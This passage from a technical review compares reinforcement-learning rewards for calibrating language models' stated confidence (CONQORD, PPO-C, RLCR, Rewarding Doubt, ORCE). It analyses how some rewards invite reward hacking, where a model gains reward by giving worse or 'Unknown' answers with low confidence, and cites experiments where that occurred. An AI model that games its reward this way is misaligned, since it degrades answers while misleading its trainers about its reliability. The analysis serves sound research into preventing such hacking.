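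This doesn't mean that a probe would have beaten CONQORD, because the probe had trained on TriviaQA questions, while CONQORD's reward model learned from conversations unrelated to TruthfulQA or Natural Questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions it hadn't trained on, the probe's ECE was 0.4819, much worse than the untrained model's 0.2820. A fair comparison would require training both methods on the same data and testing them on unfamiliar questions.

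Tao and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. The p-values cover chance variation among questions, but reinforcement learning can also give different results with a different random seed. Chance variation among questions can't explain a fall in ECE from 0.63 to 0.19, but we don't know whether a second run would also reach 0.19. By contrast, Bani-Harouni and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for nearly all their results.

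Tao and colleagues acknowledge limits on where CONQORD applies. It changes a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on commercial models whose weights are secret, although the companies that own them could. The largest model they trained had 13 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work.

### Has anyone replicated it?

No independent group appears to have published a replication of CONQORD or used it as a baseline. Researchers cite it as an early example of reinforcement learning for stated confidence but compare their own methods with others. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, for example, compared their method with the probe and three other trained methods, though they took the results for one of those three from its original paper. They object that CONQORD needs human preference data and "does not address factual calibration". It does need such data, but they are freely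 available. The second objection is fair for the reward, which doesn't involve checking answers against the facts, but the evaluation does include such checks.

By 2026, researchers had moved on to newer training methods. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) introduced one called DCPO and compared it with another, RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested both and a third, CoCA.

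The closest thing to a second test of CONQORD's idea is PPO-C, a method from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. Its reward for an answer with a stated confidence is

reward = quality + 2 × (quality − average quality) × (confidence − 0.5)

where quality is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence, and the average is a running one over past batches. As in CONQORD, higher confidence earns more reward if the answer's score is above average and less if it is below. The main difference is that PPO-C compares confidence with a fixed midpoint of 0.5 instead of with the other confidences in the batch.

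The published results for PPO-C resemble CONQORD's. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, its ECE was lower on all six test sets than before reinforcement learning, falling from 0.2075 to 0.0457 on CommonsenseQA. But AUROC rose on three test sets and fell on the other three, and it was never above 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Rewarding high confidence for above-average answers reduced overconfidence but did little to help the model's stated confidence distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

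Bani-Harouni and colleagues had less success with PPO-C. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.3607, slightly worse than their untrained model's 0.3459, and its AUROC was 0.5439 compared with 0.5858. Its accuracy was also ten points lower, so the two models probably differed in more than the confidence reward.

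## What does rewarding the order of confidence fail to guarantee?

CONQORD's order-preserving alignment reward, R_A, is higher when better-scored answers carry higher confidence. Calibration also requires the confidence values themselves to be accurate, so that, for example, 60% of the answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right. Tao and colleagues don't work out which confidences earn the most R_A, but the formula is simple enough to show that calibrated confidences usually don't.

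### The level of confidence

R_A depends only on differences between confidences, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the reward. In the earlier three-answer example, confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get the same reward as 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1.

Suppose a model is right on 35% of the questions in one half of a test and 25% in the other. If it states a confidence of 0.35 throughout the first half and 0.25 throughout the second, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If it states 0.95 and 0.85 instead, its ECE is 0.60, but R_A is the same in both cases. CONQORD has no other term that depends on whether confidence is too high overall, so any improvement in average confidence is a side effect.

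### A push towards 0 and 1

R_A is linear in each confidence. If the other answers stay fixed, raising c_i by a small amount always changes R_A at the same rate:

rate = Σ (q_i − q_j), summed over all j ≠ i

where q is the quality score. A straight line has its highest point at one end, so the best confidence is 1 for an answer that scores above the average of the others and 0 for one that scores below it.

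This conflicts with calibration even if the quality scores are perfect. Suppose quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 40% of the other 31 answers in a batch are right. The model writes an answer with a 60% chance of being right. The expected rate is 31 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 6.2, which is positive, so a confidence of 1 gets a higher expected reward than the calibrated 0.6. At an alpha of 0.4, the expected difference in total reward is 0.4 × 6.2 × 0.4, or about one point, which is as much as the quality reward increases when a right answer replaces a wrong one.

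If half of a model's answers have a 60% chance of being right and half have a 20% chance, the confidences that maximize R_A are 1 and 0. These rank the answers correctly, but the ECE is 0.30. A model that always stated a confidence of 0.4 would have an ECE of zero and an R_A of zero.

The push to the extremes also explains how CONQORD can lower average confidence without directly training the model to do so. If quality scores are spread evenly around their average, R_A pushes confidence towards 0 for about half of the answers and towards 1 for the rest, so average confidence moves towards 0.5. This shift helps an overconfident model that is right less than half the time, as LLaMA-2 7B was on both test sets, but it would make a model that was right on 95% of its training questions badly underconfident.

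The drift penalty may hold confidences back from the extremes, but at CONQORD's setting of β = 0.005 it is a weak restraint. The output probabilities that best balance reward against penalty are proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

In the example, the one-point advantage of stating 1 instead of 0.6 becomes a factor of exp(198), so the original probabilities have almost no effect. If the code averages R_A over the other answers instead of summing it, the advantage is only 0.032 points, but the factor is still about 600. If any intermediate confidences survive, a likelier reason is that training ended well before this optimum.

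### Outliers

One extreme quality score can outweigh all the others, because R_A multiplies each difference in confidence by the difference in quality scores. Tao and colleagues describe the reward as "robust to outliers", but only the order of the answers is robust in this way.

In the three-answer example, A, B and C have quality scores of 2, 0 and −2. C's rate is (−2 − 2) + (−2 − 0) = −6, so R_A correctly pushes its confidence down. Adding a garbled answer with a score of −20 adds −2 + 20 = 18 to C's rate, which becomes +12. All three original answers are now above average, so R_A pushes their confidence towards 1, even for C, the bad answer.

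A reward that counted only the signs of the differences would fit the claim better. Each pair would contribute +1 if its confidences were in the right order and −1 if they were in the wrong order, so the garbled answer could affect only one of C's three comparisons. PPO could still use this reward, even though it jumps when two confidences swap order, because PPO doesn't need a smooth reward. Counting only signs would also remove the reason to spread confidences out to 0 and 1, though it still wouldn't set their level.

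### When a worse answer pays

Tao and colleagues separated quality from confidence because they suspected that PreApproach, their single reward model, paid for bad answers with low confidence. But quality scores also appear inside R_A. With a batch of n answers and an average confidence of c̄, one additional point of quality changes an answer's total reward by

1 + α × n × (c_i − c̄)

The 1 comes from the quality reward and the rest from R_A. With 32 answers and an alpha of 0.4, the sum is negative whenever the answer's confidence is more than about 0.08 below the batch average. If the average is 0.6 and the model states a confidence of 0.2, each one-point drop in quality raises the total reward by 4.12 points.

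This is confidence reward hacking, the problem that the second reward was supposed to solve. The incentive applies only to answers with below-average confidence, because R_A increases the reward for quality when confidence is above average. If a model learned to follow this incentive, its answers would get better on easy questions and worse on hard ones.

Whether a worse answer can get a higher reward depends on the implementation. The published formula sums over the other answers. If the code instead divides that sum by the number of other answers, each extra point of quality always adds at least 0.6 points to the total reward, so a worse answer never gets a higher reward. The batch of 32 ran on eight GPUs, and if each GPU compares only its own four answers, a worse answer gets a higher reward only when its confidence is more than 0.625 below their average confidence.

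The published results show little sign of reward hacking, since accuracy hardly changed as alpha rose from 0 to 1. With the sum over 32 answers and an alpha of 1, the threshold would be only 0.03 below the average. Either the code uses a smaller scale than the formula implies, or training stopped before the models learned the shortcut.

### A reward for honest confidence

Proper scoring rules avoid pushing confidence to the extremes by comparing each confidence with the outcome. The best-known example, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

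Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it in a method called RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The reward for an answer with confidence c is

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is the same as

p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals p and negative otherwise. The first term, p², grows with the chance of being right. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. For the answer with a 60% chance, a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36 and a confidence of 1 gives 0.20, regardless of the other answers in the batch.

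Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third. They trained a comparison model, called RLVR, the same way but rewarded it only for correctness.

| Measure | Original model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
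| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar tasks, ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The confidence term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also improved discrimination, which was much harder to improve in CONQORD's evaluation. On six unfamiliar datasets, the ECE was still large at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model can give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

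Part of the gain came from the prompt, which told the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without that analysis, while the RLVR model had an ECE of 0.34 with it, so the reward contributed far more than the prompt.

### Which rewards invite wrong answers?

Used alone, the Brier score encourages honest confidence but not good answers. A model that honestly states a confidence of 0.5 loses 0.25 points on average, while one that writes nonsense and states 0 loses nothing. The next table gives the expected reward for an honest confidence under four rewards. Nonsense with a confidence of 0 gets 0 in every row, so wherever the entry is negative, a model gets a higher expected reward by writing nonsense.

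| Reward | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | −0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Correctness + log score | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. It is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no lower limit, so a constant bonus for correctness can't always outweigh the penalty.

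Tan and colleagues worked out general conditions for a reward that invites no hacking. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. Higher confidence must never lower f or raise g. At every confidence, the slopes must also balance:

c × f′(c) = −(1 − c) × g′(c)

So a model with an honest confidence of c gains nothing on average by stating a slightly higher or lower one. Finally, at the lowest confidence, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. The Brier penalty alone fails it, because f(0) is −1 and g(0) is 0.

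R_A fails the balance condition at almost every confidence level. If quality is 1 or 0 and the other answers stay fixed, both slopes are constant and balance only when confidence equals the share of the other answers that are right. When the sum runs over 32 answers, CONQORD's total reward also fails the last condition unless the average confidence of the other answers is below about 0.08.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards to see whether hacking occurs in practice. These are the resulting accuracies on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

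| Reward | BigMath, easy | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.9540 | 0.5308 | 0.6273 | 0.2100 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 0.9529 | 0.5108 | 0.6317 | 0.2028 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 0.9530 | 0.0000 | 0.5296 | 0.0958 |
| Correctness + log score | 0.9388 | 0.0001 | 0.2022 | 0.0204 |

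With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving right answers even to easy problems. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty had no visible effect on easy BigMath problems, where the model is nearly always right, but on HotpotQA it cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. One would expect this pattern if the model gives up only where trying to answer wouldn't increase its reward.

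However, even when a reward gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, reinforcement learning can fail for other reasons. Another reward in the experiment met all the theory's conditions for ruling out that incentive, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell to 0.3312.

### Preference scores and truth

RLCR checks each answer against a known correct one, while CONQORD relies on the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences.

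*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that a reward model can give a bad answer a higher score when it comes with high confidence. Leng and three colleagues made two copies of answers that people had rejected, and attached a high confidence to one copy and a low confidence to the other. A reward model based on Llama 3 8B scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,785 times and the low-confidence copy higher 177 times. The bias was usually weaker in other reward models when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence.

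CONQORD's quality score ignores the stated confidence, so it avoids this bias, but it can still rate a worse answer above a better one. When no confidences were attached, the same Llama 3 reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 514 of 2,974 pairs (17%). In such pairs, R_A would reward higher confidence in the worse answer.

Comparing answers to different questions adds another source of error, because the reward model's training loss never compares them. The model could therefore score every answer about peaches five points too high. In R_A, that error could lift "Georgia" above the batch average and push its confidence towards 1. Offsets that large are unlikely in a well-trained reward model, but its training doesn't prevent smaller ones.

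*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also complicates the case against PreApproach. Like PreApproach, its PPO-M method has a single reward model judge the answer and confidence together. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, PPO-M kept accuracy within about 1.5 percentage points of ordinary PPO and lowered ECE on all six test sets. PPO-M starts from a reward model that can already judge answers, and only a quarter of its single-turn training prompts ask for a confidence. Either difference might explain why it kept its accuracy.

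Bani-Harouni and colleagues got a worse result on TriviaQA, where PPO-M's accuracy was 0.5749, compared with 0.6310 for the untrained model. They don't describe how they ran it, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

### Scoring confidence after the answer

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method, Rewarding Doubt, prevents hacking by using PPO to reward only the model's stated confidence. The model first writes an answer, which becomes a fixed part of the prompt. In a separate step, it writes a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with probabilities clipped near 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties.

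Tan and colleagues found that using the log score alone to train answers and confidence together reduced accuracy on easy BigMath problems to 0.0001. In Rewarding Doubt, the model can't increase its reward by answering badly, because the answer already exists when the scoring begins. Training left Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA almost unchanged, at 0.6310 before and 0.6309 after, while ECE fell from 0.3459 to 0.0226 and AUROC rose from 0.5858 to 0.8592.

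The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.4480 to 0.1145, but on CommonsenseQA it stayed at about 0.29. The method also doesn't try to improve the answers, so a developer who wants better ones needs separate training.

CONQORD could adopt the two-step design. If R_A rewarded only the confidence, the model could no longer gain reward by lowering the quality of an answer, whatever the batch size. R_A would still push confidence to 0 and 1, and it would still be sensitive to outliers.

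*ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for ordering with the two-step design, which fixes the answer before the model states a confidence. The method uses several completions by the model to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, then rewards higher confidence for answers with higher estimates. Li and colleagues report better calibration and failure prediction, with accuracy largely preserved.

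ORCE replaces preference scores with an estimate of correctness, which is closer to what confidence should express. If that estimate depends on agreement among samples, a widespread misconception could still look like a reliable answer. A reward based only on ranks can't set the level of confidence, for the same reason that R_A can't.

### The case for ordering

RLCR and Rewarding Doubt both require a way to check whether an answer is right. Checking is easy for mathematics and trivia but much harder for advice on a cover letter or a summary of a long report. People can still say which of two summaries is better, and rewarding the order of confidence uses these comparisons instead of correctness labels.

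Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their method could take its correctness signal from a reward model instead. Someone would then have to decide which scores count as correct, which a reward for ordering doesn't require.

For some uses, only the order matters. A company that can afford to have people check a tenth of a chatbot's answers needs to know which tenth is least reliable, not whether the chatbot's confidence in those answers is 0.2 or 0.7. If the level does matter, recalibration after training can correct it, as long as the order is good.

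This argument supports ordering more than it supports R_A. If a model states only confidences of 0 and 1, the company can't use them to decide which of the many answers rated 0 to check first. Correcting the confidence level afterwards can't restore distinctions that training has erased.
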